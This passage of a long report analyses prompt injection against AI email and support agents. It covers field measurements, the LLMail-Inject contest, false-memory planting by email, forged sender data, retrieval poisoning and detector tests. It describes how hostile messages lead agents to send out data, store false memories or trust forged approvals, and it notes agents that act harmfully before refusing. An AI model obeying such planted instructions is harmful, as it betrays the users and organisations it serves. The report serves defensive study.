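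A successful attempt would also be hard to notice, because no data leaves the organisation, no account is taken over, and the recruiter sees a highly ranked candidate, as the tool is meant to produce. The person harmed is another applicant, who never learns why they missed the shortlist. A recruiter who reads the top-ranked CVs closely will probably reject an unsuitable one. The harm is greater where the software rejects everyone below a certain score and nobody checks.

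Barracuda gives an example of such a CV but doesn't report how many it found or what share of applicants do this. The best comparison is with websites, where Google found businesses hiding text to make AI assistants recommend them over competitors. An automated marketing tool appeared to have generated one elaborate version. If marketing tools can do this for websites, similar tools could add hidden text to sales enquiries or CVs, including for people who would not have written it themselves.

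### Google's measurement of the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search, covering several months, for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots with 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google described the archive as covering the English-speaking web. It leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying.

Google's team first searched for well-known phrases from prompt injections. Most matches were false alarms, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. The team then used Gemini to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged in its page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

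Most of the genuine injections were fairly harmless. Some made an assistant change its tone as a joke, and some asked it to add useful context to a summary. Others promoted a business or told AI systems to stay away, including one that tried to send them to a page that never finished loading. Google classed only two types as malicious: instructions to steal data, of which it found a small number, and instructions to delete files from the user's computer. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

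The number of pages in the malicious group rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google interprets this as growing interest, and it may be right. But it published no absolute count, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The snapshots also vary in size, perhaps from 2 billion pages to 3 billion. Google doesn't state whether it adjusted for this, so a larger snapshot could explain part of the rise.

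The search began with familiar phrases, so it would also miss an instruction written in ordinary business prose, like the email that got past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak. Skilled attackers are more likely to write that way, so the low sophistication Google observed may partly reflect its search method. Google acknowledges that the search might miss uncommon wording.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Both findings can be true, because one person can copy a crude template onto many sites.

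Trends in attacks planted in web pages are poor evidence of trends in attacks sent by email. Someone who plants an attack in a web page usually doesn't know whose assistant will read it, while the sender of an email chooses the recipient and can refer to that person's suppliers or current projects. Many of the motives Google found, such as keeping AI crawlers away, have no obvious counterpart in email. Email also passes through filters that web pages don't. Attackers might be less active in email than on the web, or they might be more active because an inbox assistant can reach more valuable data. Common Crawl contains no private mail, so it can't be used to tell which.

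### How many organisations are exposed

The danger also depends on how many AI systems read messages from outside, and surveys give only indirect evidence of this. IT Brew cites a 2026 report from the cybersecurity company Mimecast in which 55% of the organisations surveyed "use AI for threat detection and real-time monitoring", up from 46% a year earlier. The respondents came from around the world, but IT Brew doesn't say how many there were or how Mimecast chose them.

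The survey question covers any kind of AI, whether or not it reads email, including older statistical classifiers that can't follow instructions. Mimecast sells AI defence products, so it benefits if readers conclude that most of their competitors already use them. Still, the result suggests that a growing share of organisations use AI for defence. A language model that reads incoming mail for this purpose is another system that strangers can try to influence, though a filter without other tools can do little more than let a bad email through.

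The Microsoft figure in Capsule's announcement, that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with low-code or no-code tools, counts companies rather than agents. A company whose one agent answers staff questions about holidays counts the same as a company whose agent replies to every customer's email. The Fortune 500 are also very large American firms, so the figure is weak evidence about schools or small retailers. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells tools for building agents.

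Neither figure gives the share of organisations with an agent that reads outside messages and can also reach private data or take action. That share would measure exposure much better, but because it counts organisations, it would still understate the importance of very large deployments. The Meta case involved one company and one tool, but it put Instagram users who had never contacted the assistant at risk.

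### What the counts miss

The figures variously measure attempts, successes and harm. An attempt means that someone sent or published hostile text, a success means that the AI system did what the attacker wanted, and harm means that somebody lost something as a result. Readers cannot estimate harm from a count of attempts unless they also know the success rate.

| Evidence | Attempts | Successes | Harm |
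|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April to May 2026 | Total not published | Up to 20,225 accounts entered | Owners lost control of accounts; data theft unknown |
| Bertiger and Wescott, May 2026 | A few dozen distinct cases in one week | None seen | None reported |
| Barracuda, July 2026 | Over a million phishing scams with hidden text | Not measured | Not measured |
| Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026 | One campaign of unknown size | None reported | None reported |
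| Google, November 2025 to February 2026 | A 32% rise from an unknown number | Not measured | Not measured |

Meta is the only row with confirmed successes, but it involved a missing authorisation check, so it can't be used to estimate how often hidden instructions succeed. Confirmed victims of hidden instructions in email seem to be few. Darktrace's post *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) puts the attested victims of prompt injection at only a handful. Darktrace sells email security and would benefit from a larger number, so its low figure is fairly credible.

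There may be more victims than the few we know about. People noticed the Instagram takeovers because owners were locked out and hackers posted videos and defaced famous accounts. Even so, Meta took 44 days to discover the exploitation. An attacker who used an email assistant to copy a contract would lock nobody out, would have no reason to publicise it and might leave logs that look normal.

Uneven detection also affects the counts. A security company counts only the messages that its customers receive and its tools flag, so better tools can raise the count even if attackers send the same number of emails. Sublime and Barracuda give their counts without the total number of emails examined. A few dozen padded emails in a week would be a serious problem among a thousand emails but negligible among a billion.

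Security companies' commercial interest in reporting many attacks also affects which number they put in the headline. Over a million emails with hidden text is more striking than the number that deceived a language model, which is harder to establish and might be close to zero. Wescott's statement that he had not seen the padding work deserves more weight, as does Darktrace's admission, because both go against that interest.

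The companies that build AI products have the opposite incentive. According to The Decoder, Meta resisted calling the takeovers a data breach, arguing that nobody had broken into its own systems. Days later it reported them to Maine on a data breach form. Without that filing, the public might still not know the total. But breach notification laws mainly cover personal data, so a company would usually have no duty to tell anyone if its assistant gave an employee a false summary or ranked a dishonest applicant first.

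## Controlled experiments on attack by message

Field reports rarely include a success rate, because nobody knows how many hostile messages attackers sent. Experimenters can calculate one because they know every message sent and can check what the model did with it. But the result depends heavily on the mailbox, model and attacker's goal they choose.

The most detailed results on email come from a public contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to take control of a simulated email assistant (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). Microsoft employed several of the organisers.

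### How the contest worked

Each contestant wrote the subject and body of an email, and the organisers' software put it in a mailbox of invented messages. A simulated user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary. The attack succeeded if the assistant used its email tool to send particular content to a particular address, although the user had not asked it to send anything.

The contest had four levels:

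- **Level 1:** the user asked for a summary of the two most recent emails, one of which was the attacker's.
- **Level 2:** the user asked for a summary of the ten most recent emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
- **Level 3:** the user asked about a project, and a retrieval step chose the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email had to be among them.
- **Level 4:** retrieval worked as in level 3, but the assistant also had to send out a profit forecast from another email.

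Level 4 is the closest to EchoLeak.

At each level, contestants faced one of five defences. Spotlighting marks the text of the emails and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. Prompt Shield is Microsoft's text classifier for detecting injections. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether it has drifted to another task. The model judge is a second language model instructed to flag injections. The fifth defence combined the other four.

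In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, the organisers ran every combination of level and defence on two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for a total of 40 versions of the task.

Contestants were adaptive attackers, meaning they knew the defence and could change the attack until it worked. They had public descriptions of each defence, and after every attempt they learned whether the email had reached the model, avoided detection and triggered the tool. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and there were cash prizes. But contestants couldn't see the assistant's answers, its instructions or the exact name of the email tool.

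### What happened to 371,000 emails

Contestants submitted about 371,000 emails in the first phase, and 362,000 of them reached the model. The share is high partly because levels 1 and 2 always gave the model the attacker's email. At levels 3 and 4, contestants knew the topic of the user's question and could write about it.

About 180,000 emails reached the model without setting off a detector. The assistant called the email tool in response to 7,200 of these. It used the right address in 6,100 cases, and in 3,000 of those the content was also right. These 3,000 complete successes made up about 0.8% of all submissions.

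The organisers also recorded the assistant's response to the 183,000 emails that a detector flagged. Those emails produced 34,000 tool calls, of which 21,400 had the right address and the right content. The detectors therefore caught about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The real figure is somewhat higher, because some of the 3,000 successful attacks faced only spotlighting, which doesn't flag emails.

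Flagged emails triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which wording that avoids detection is less effective on the model. That is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Some contestants sent harmless emails to see how the defences reacted, and these would neither be flagged nor trigger the tool. The unflagged group also includes every email sent against spotlighting, a defence meant to make tool calls rarer.

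### Why most emails failed but many teams succeeded

Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated a team success rate to show whether a persistent attacker would get through. This is the number of teams that solved a version of the task divided by the number that tried it. At level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams eventually beat the text classifier, 32% beat the model judge and 17% beat all the defences together.

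These figures are compatible with the 0.8%. A team whose only success was its two-hundredth email would have a success rate of 0.5% per email but would still have obtained the profit forecast. The team figure is therefore more relevant to a determined attacker, though it covers only teams that chose to try that version.

Teams that beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the model judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded. The number of submissions varied very widely between teams. For the text classifier, the standard deviation was 426, almost five times the average, so a few teams must have needed a great many attempts while most needed far fewer.

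An organisation might notice 500 strange emails from one sender, particularly if its detector flagged most of them. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on a private account, as the researchers in the case reports did, and send the organisation only the email that works.

GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack at level 1, where its context held only two emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues had expected the reverse, and they suggest that longer contexts may weaken the effect of the model's training to put its operator's instructions first. The position of the attacker's email also changed between levels, so context length may not be the only cause. If length is the main cause, an assistant that summarises a morning's mail all at once is easier to attack than one that summarises two messages at a time.

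### What the detectors caught

After the contest, the organisers ran the detectors on all 25,323 distinct first-phase emails that had triggered the tool. Recall, the share of attacks a detector flags, ranged from 60% for the text classifier to 99.4% for the model judge. They also ran the detectors on 1,000 emails from a public research collection of staff emails from Enron, a failed energy company. These are real office messages, so any alarm counts as a false positive.

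| Defence | Recall, first-phase attacks | False positives, Enron emails | Teams that beat it at level 4 with GPT-4o-mini | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 0% | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Raises no alarms | Raises no alarms | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 76% | 4% | 44% | 159 |
| Model judge | 99.4% | 5% | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 99.8% | 10% | 17% | Not reported |

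The model judge flagged 99.4% of the attacks in the recall test, yet nearly a third of teams beat it at level 4. The test included emails that contestants had written against other defences or with no detector in place, while the teams at level 4 were trying to beat the judge itself. High recall on collected attacks therefore shows how well a detector works against attackers who haven't prepared for it, and the detector can be much less effective against those who have.

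The text classifier probably did worst because many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary work messages, which are also full of instructions. The finding is more credible because Microsoft makes this classifier and its researchers had no commercial reason to report that it was the weakest detector.

The results for spotlighting also show why a defence has to be tested on legitimate tasks. Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3 with a long context. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't process the altered text, in which case the model would have been little use for summarising email either.

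### False alarms in an ordinary mailbox

A detector's usefulness also depends on what share of the messages it reads are hostile. Suppose a company receives 10,000 harmless emails and 10 hostile ones, and its detector has 60% recall, like the text classifier, and an assumed false positive rate of 1%. It would flag about 6 hostile emails and 100 harmless ones.

- Of the 10 hostile emails, it flags 6 and misses 4.
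- Of the 10,000 harmless emails, it flags 100.

The company gets 106 alarms, and only 6 of them, or about one in 18, are real. Most are false even though the detector classifies 99% of harmless emails correctly, because harmless emails outnumber hostile ones by a thousand to one. If only one email were hostile, the company would still get about 100 false alarms and would have a 40% chance of missing the attack.

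The text classifier's false alarm rate may be lower than the 1% assumed here, since it flagged none of the 1,000 Enron emails. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 30 false alarms in this mailbox. The model judge would probably catch all 10 hostile emails, but at the 5% rate measured on Enron it would also flag 500 harmless ones. Switching on every detector would raise false alarms to 1,000.

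Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If an employee spends two minutes checking each alarm, all 500 will take almost 17 hours. If the assistant just leaves flagged emails for the recipient to read, each false alarm means one email isn't summarised.

### The second phase

The organisers strengthened the defences and ran the contest again in March and April 2025. They added a blocklist of first-phase attacks and close paraphrases, updated the text classifier, used newer models in TaskTracker and rewrote the judge's instructions. They also added warnings to the assistant's instructions and removed special formatting from incoming emails. Contestants made 90,916 submissions, this time only at levels 1 and 2.

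No contestant beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on, which is encouraging because the contestants knew what they were facing. But the second phase was shorter than the first, attracted about a quarter as many submissions, and left out the two levels with retrieval. The organisers also made all their changes at once, so they can't tell which improvement mattered most.

The attackers had also improved. The original text classifier's recall fell from 60% on first-phase attacks to 43% on second-phase attacks, and the updated version's fell from 68% to 49%. The model judge's recall fell only from 99.4% to 96.5%, while TaskTracker's rose. An organisation that tested a text classifier on older attacks could overestimate its protection against newer ones.

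### The same attacks on later models

The organisers then replayed the collected attacks on models that were not in the contest. They counted unauthorised tool calls, so the results measure how well the models resist attacks, not whether a detector would have caught them.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning | 23% |

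Meta trained SecAlign specifically to resist prompt injection, and attacks on it succeed less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks. On other tests of agents, attacks on GPT-5 have succeeded 0.2% of the time or less. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and those of the replays to the tests' repeated use of a small number of attack templates, since a model can do well by learning to recognise them. The replays used emails from hundreds of people, and nobody had adapted them to the new models.

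GPT-5.4 sorted successful second-phase attacks into 12 families and wrote 500 new emails based on them. Ninety (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

GPT-5.4-mini was nine times as easy to attack as GPT-5.2, despite its higher version number. An organisation that handles thousands of tickets a day has a financial reason to choose a small model. It should test the exact model it plans to use, because a result for another model by the same developer may not apply.

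### How far the contest's results apply

Nearly all the attacks tried to make the assistant send an email. This kept the results comparable, but an organisation may be more worried about a changed bank account or a false summary. The methods sometimes worked for other goals too. When the organisers adapted some attacks and tested them on GPT-4o, it uploaded a file in 28% of cases and deleted a calendar event in 45%.

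The contest also used old models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, which came out in 2024. Some newer models are much harder to mislead, as The Decoder's report on Opus 5 suggests, so the success rates do not predict how often attacks would succeed against a company that uses one of the best current models. The contest's findings about detectors and repeated attempts depend less on the choice of model.

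The experiment used an invented mailbox with no ordinary spam filter and no real user to notice anything odd. Outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment, because Microsoft has not released its text classifier. They can still check the results, since the organisers published the attacks and each defence's response to them.

### False memories planted by email

The contest ended as soon as the assistant sent the email. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an email could make a lasting change to an assistant's memory. The paper studied personal agents, which keep notes between conversations and read the user's mail. Its attack, MemGhost, uses a single email to plant a false memory.

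The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply to the user, and the memory affected its answer to a later question in a new session. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. Beforehand, the researchers trained a small model to write such emails by practising on their own imitation of a personal agent.

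The researchers tested the attack on two agents, using 56 cases that had not been part of training. One agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running on GPT-5.4. The other, which the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Agent | Scheduled inbox check, no user present | User asks about the inbox | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
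| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code toolkit with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

For the last column, the researchers added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. This made hidden success far less common, especially for OpenClaw. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 68% of cases. The report usually gave the user a chance to notice and delete the memory, but that helps only if someone reads the report, and a scheduled check may not produce a message.

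The researchers also tried five standard types of hand-written attack, and none fully succeeded in any case against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. A company that tested its assistant only with well-known attacks like these might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The 87.5% overstates how easily an attacker could plant just any memory. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 cases, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw, and kept only the 108 that changed its later behaviour. If they had kept all 200, and the other 92 had failed again, the success rate would have been about 47%. The higher figure is still relevant, because an attacker can choose a memory that is likely to work. The test had only 56 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

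The experiment started with the email already in the inbox and included no spam filter or sender authentication. Zhang and colleagues argue that authentication would not solve the problem, because an attacker can send from a genuine domain of their own. They are right, but a spam filter might still have removed some of the emails, and the experiment didn't measure how many. The paper is a preprint with an unfinished sentence in its limitations section, so its details may change.

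For the purchasing manager described earlier, a false memory could be worse than a false summary. A summary misleads its reader once, but a stored note about a supplier's new bank account could affect the answer to every later question about that supplier, long after the manager had deleted the email.

### Forged sender details

An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested messages with false information about themselves, such as who wrote them. The email system records the true sender, but text in the body leads the model to treat part of the message as somebody else's.

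The agent still does what the user asked, but it works from false information. A defence that checks for unauthorised instructions may therefore detect nothing. If a manager tells an assistant to act only on approvals from the finance director, an attacker only has to get the assistant to accept a forged approval as genuine.

The first test gave six models structured data and asked simple questions about it, such as who had sent an email. The models gave the attacker's false answer in 31% to 43% of cases, depending on the model. Only 15 of the 112 cases involved email. The others involved calendars, shared files, comments on code and similar records, so the range is not a success rate for email.

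Choi and colleagues tested complete agents running on GPT-5.2, using an adapted version of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no added defence, 0.2% of 935 attacks using the benchmark's ordinary prompt injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks using forged data. Only 2% of the newly generated LLMail-Inject attacks worked on the same model. Its training seems to have made it good at ignoring unauthorised instructions but not at judging where information came from.

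Most of the added defences still let many attacks through. One input filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 35% of the ordinary injections but none of the forged data. Adding hard-to-guess random codes to the names of data fields reduced the attack success rate to 28.7%. Strict tracking of where every piece of data came from stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence.

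Choi and colleagues also gave ChatGPT and Claude an email with a forged sender. When the user asked who had sent it, both assistants named the wrong person. In Slack, an ordinary workspace member posted a message that Anthropic's Claude Code attributed to the channel's administrator. The researchers report no success rates for these demonstrations, which show only that the attack can work on real products.

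Sender authentication doesn't prevent this either, because the email does come from the attacker's address. The rule that an assistant should act only for trusted senders is therefore much safer if ordinary software enforces it, since a model that works out the sender from its context can be wrong, while a program that reads the address from the email system is unaffected by anything in the body.

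### Whether a planted email reaches the model

An attack on a search-based assistant fails if the search never finds the hostile email. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this retrieval step in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. Many earlier researchers had assumed that the search would find the email. Search-based assistants usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question.

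Researchers took 100 questions from each of 11 public document collections. For each question, they added one hostile text to the collection and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. The texts never appeared in their original form. When the researchers added a few words chosen by an automated search, the texts appeared nearly every time in most collections. In the two hardest collections, adding about 15 tokens usually raised the success rate above 80%. Preparing a text for one question cost as little as $0.21.

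The finding that unprepared text never appears offers limited reassurance. The hostile text was a general command unrelated to the question, so a search was unlikely to find it. A real attacker can write about the topic, as the LLMail-Inject contestants and the EchoLeak researchers did.

Near-perfect retrieval also depended on favourable conditions. The attacker prepared each text for a known question and usually had access to the embedding model that the target system used. Results varied widely when the researchers prepared a text on one model and tested it on another. Text prepared on a small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. An attacker who had to guess both the question and the model would do worse.

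None of the 11 collections contains email, but a separate test included an email assistant. A user asked a group of cooperating agents running on GPT-4o about a common work topic, and a single planted email led the agents to send out SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. The reported success rate is over 80% in the abstract but up to 80% in the introduction. Chang and colleagues say the mailbox already held many relevant emails on the topic, so the planted email had to compete with them.

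Retrieval is no barrier when a support agent automatically reads every new ticket.

### Email and chat compared with other environments

DTap is a test platform that imitates more than 50 online services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* to compare several popular systems for building and running agents. Attacks from a third party rather than the user succeeded most often against agents built with Google's toolkit (55.7%) and least often against Claude Code (just over 25%).

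These rates come from attacks that the researchers had refined against a stand-in agent and that people then reviewed for quality, so a typical hostile email would succeed less often. The averages also combine many kinds of attack, including some that tamper with the agent's tools or with the files that give it new skills, which a stranger who can only send a message usually can't do.

Chen and colleagues found that attacks through tools and skills succeeded more often than attacks through content in the agent's surroundings, such as emails. They suggest that agents are more careful with such content because they treat it as coming from outside. However, agents were significantly more vulnerable in Gmail, WhatsApp and calendars than in payment, shopping and travel services. The summary of findings doesn't give separate rates for email or support tickets, so it can't be used to estimate how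 often an attack on a particular helpdesk would work.

Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. Chen and colleagues think this happens because the agents call several tools at once without considering the effect of each. As with the late warning from Manus, the refusal comes after the damage, so a company testing its agent has to check which tools the agent called.

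## Tests of defences: filters, model training, separated designs and human approval

An organisation can try to stop a hostile message by filtering messages before they reach the model, choosing a model trained to ignore unauthorised instructions, designing the system so that outside text can't determine the assistant's actions, or asking a person to approve those actions. Researchers have tested all of these defences, but seldom against the same attacks, and most of them make the assistant less useful.

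### What sender authentication establishes

Mail servers check where an email came from before any filter looks at its wording. They mostly use three standards:

- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework):** the owner of a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail):** the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that the domain signed the message and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way.
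- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance):** the domain in the "From" address that the recipient sees must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

A pass shows that the domain authorised the message, which makes it much harder for a stranger to send mail from the retailer's domain. But it doesn't show which person at the domain wrote the message, whether a thief controls the account, or whether the sender is honest. An attacker can register a new domain, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the checks apply to the colleague.

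Email sender authentication is still useful to an AI agent if ordinary software, rather than the model, applies the result, because forged sender details can deceive a model. Web forms have no equivalent check.

### A detector built for email agents

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) tested a filter for email assistants. It combines a classifier based on words and phrases, classifiers for each stage of an attack, fixed rules, and a check for emails that request an action the user didn't ask for. A formula then turns these signals into one risk score. Much of the training data came from LLMail-Inject, the public contest described in the previous section.

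Their results show how quickly a detector can go out of date. They trained a text classifier to predict whether a contest email would trigger the email tool, and measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real. The classifier scored 0.527 when they split the emails at random into training and test sets, but 0.077 when they trained it on the contest's first phase and tested it on the second. Testing on the later phase is closer to real use, because a company's detector will face attacks written after its training.

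Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the later stages of an attack are easier to learn, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Given that the assistant had called the email tool, the classifier predicted whether it had used the attacker's intended address with an F1 of 0.939, even across phases. But most tool calls in the contest did use that address. Among unflagged first-phase emails, 6,100 out of 7,200 did, so a classifier that always answered "yes" would score about 0.92. The area under the curve (AUC), which is not inflated in this way, was 0.625, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

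Their advice to check what a tool call contains is still sound, because ordinary software can compare an outgoing email's recipient with an approved list without predicting anything.

Harmless messages that look suspicious caused many false alarms. NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. A detector trained without such examples flagged 65.2% of them. After training on some of the prompts, it flagged 0.6% of those held back for testing. A support desk training a detector should therefore include its own harmless tickets that look suspicious, such as one in which a customer quotes a security warning.

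The full system has a lenient setting for messages that a person will review and a strict one for blocking. In a test on synthetic attacks from NVIDIA, the lenient setting caught every attack but flagged 27.7% of the harmless NotInject prompts. The strict setting flagged only 2.1% of those prompts but caught 2.3% of the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to judge each message, caught 75% at a similar false alarm rate. The custom detector did better than GPT-4.1-mini on another collection, BIPIA, and can run on the organisation's own computers, which avoids sending every email to an outside service.

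Adding random harmless email text did not reduce the detector's recall. This is mildly encouraging, given the padded phishing emails that Sublime Security found. But an attacker who knew how the detector scored words could choose harmless words that made it miss attacks.

### Choosing a filter by its benchmark score

Organisations often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether those scores predict how 15 detectors behave inside an agent. He used two simulated environments: AgentDojo, and τ-bench, which imitates customer service at a retailer and an airline. He ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model to produce records known to be harmless, then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data.

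False alarms stopped many ordinary tasks. In one, the detector PIGuard scored a tool's short confirmation of a password update as a certain attack. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless records in AgentDojo. Tasks needed about 3.5 records on average, and one alarm is enough to stop a task, so the detector would have blocked 69.1% of them. A company should count blocked tasks as well as the false positive rate, since even a 1% rate would stop about 3% of tasks of this length.

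To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold to flag 1% of harmless text. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, probably because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The form of the training text mattered more than the attack wording. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attack sentences used in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of a record, and it caught those no more often than unfamiliar ones.

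The best detector for agents, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of attacks in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms. Its training text resembled tool output. On BIPIA, which includes emails, it caught only 37.7%, so a company can't assume it would do as well on an inbox. Liu is the paper's only author and used an AI system to write the code and draft the text, but he has published the code so others can check the results.

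These attacks came from existing benchmarks, so nobody had adapted them to the detectors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. The researchers, several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used programs that generate an attack, check how the defence responds and try again. They also ran a contest with over 500 people.

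The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. PIGuard may have resisted better partly because it flags text so readily. Liu found that, at its normal setting, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary workplace instructions.

The search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which real attackers rarely get. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth using against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the hidden instructions found in the field so far have been unsophisticated. A filter that deletes flagged messages will sometimes delete a legitimate one, so it is usually safer to keep flagged messages away from the agent and leave them for a person.

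### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the parts of the context by priority. The developer's instructions usually come first and the user's second. Material that the model reads while working, such as an email, should have no authority of its own. Developers train the model on examples in which lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and reward it for following that instruction and finishing the original task.

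Model training has an advantage over a filter because the model can read a hostile email, ignore the instructions in it and still summarise the rest. Training can also protect summaries, where there may be no tool call for other software to check.

But models learn the hierarchy through training, and nothing enforces it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked models trained to resist injection, most of the automated attacks imitated the developer's instructions.

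Tests of Meta's SecAlign show how much a result depends on the attacker. Attacks from AgentDojo's fixed set succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 32% for the replayed LLMail-Inject emails. The rate was 96% when Nasr and colleagues used a program to search for attacks that worked on this model. The tasks also differed, so the attacker's effort doesn't fully explain the gaps. Even so, a company that expected determined attackers would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the 2% figure.

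The ranking also gives little protection when the outsider is the user, such as a stranger talking to a support chatbot, because the model is supposed to follow a user's reasonable requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A company with a public chatbot would need to test it against both prompt injection and malicious requests from users.

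### What developers report about their newest models

Developers publish their safety tests of a new model in a system card. The most detailed injection figures come from Anthropic. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* says that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services, and gives a resistance score instead of an attack success rate. The two companies' figures therefore can't be compared directly.

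Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for several companies' models from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table below combines them with older results reported by VentureBeat and in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
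|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | Not stated | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | Not stated | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | Not stated | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
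| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Average per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Average per attempt | On | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | Not stated | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | Not stated | 16.5% |
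| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | Not stated | 20.0% |

The tests in the table differ too much to rank every model. But Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 and the other companies' models on the same Gray Swan test. Anthropic published this comparison itself, so a customer might want an independent tester to repeat it. The figures also don't cover the newer models Anthropic has since released, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

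In the browser tests, the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs around the model in its own product cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. A company that builds an email agent on the same model may not have these safeguards, in which case the higher figure could be more relevant. The company should ask its supplier which of them apply to its agent.

### What repeated attempts do to a small number

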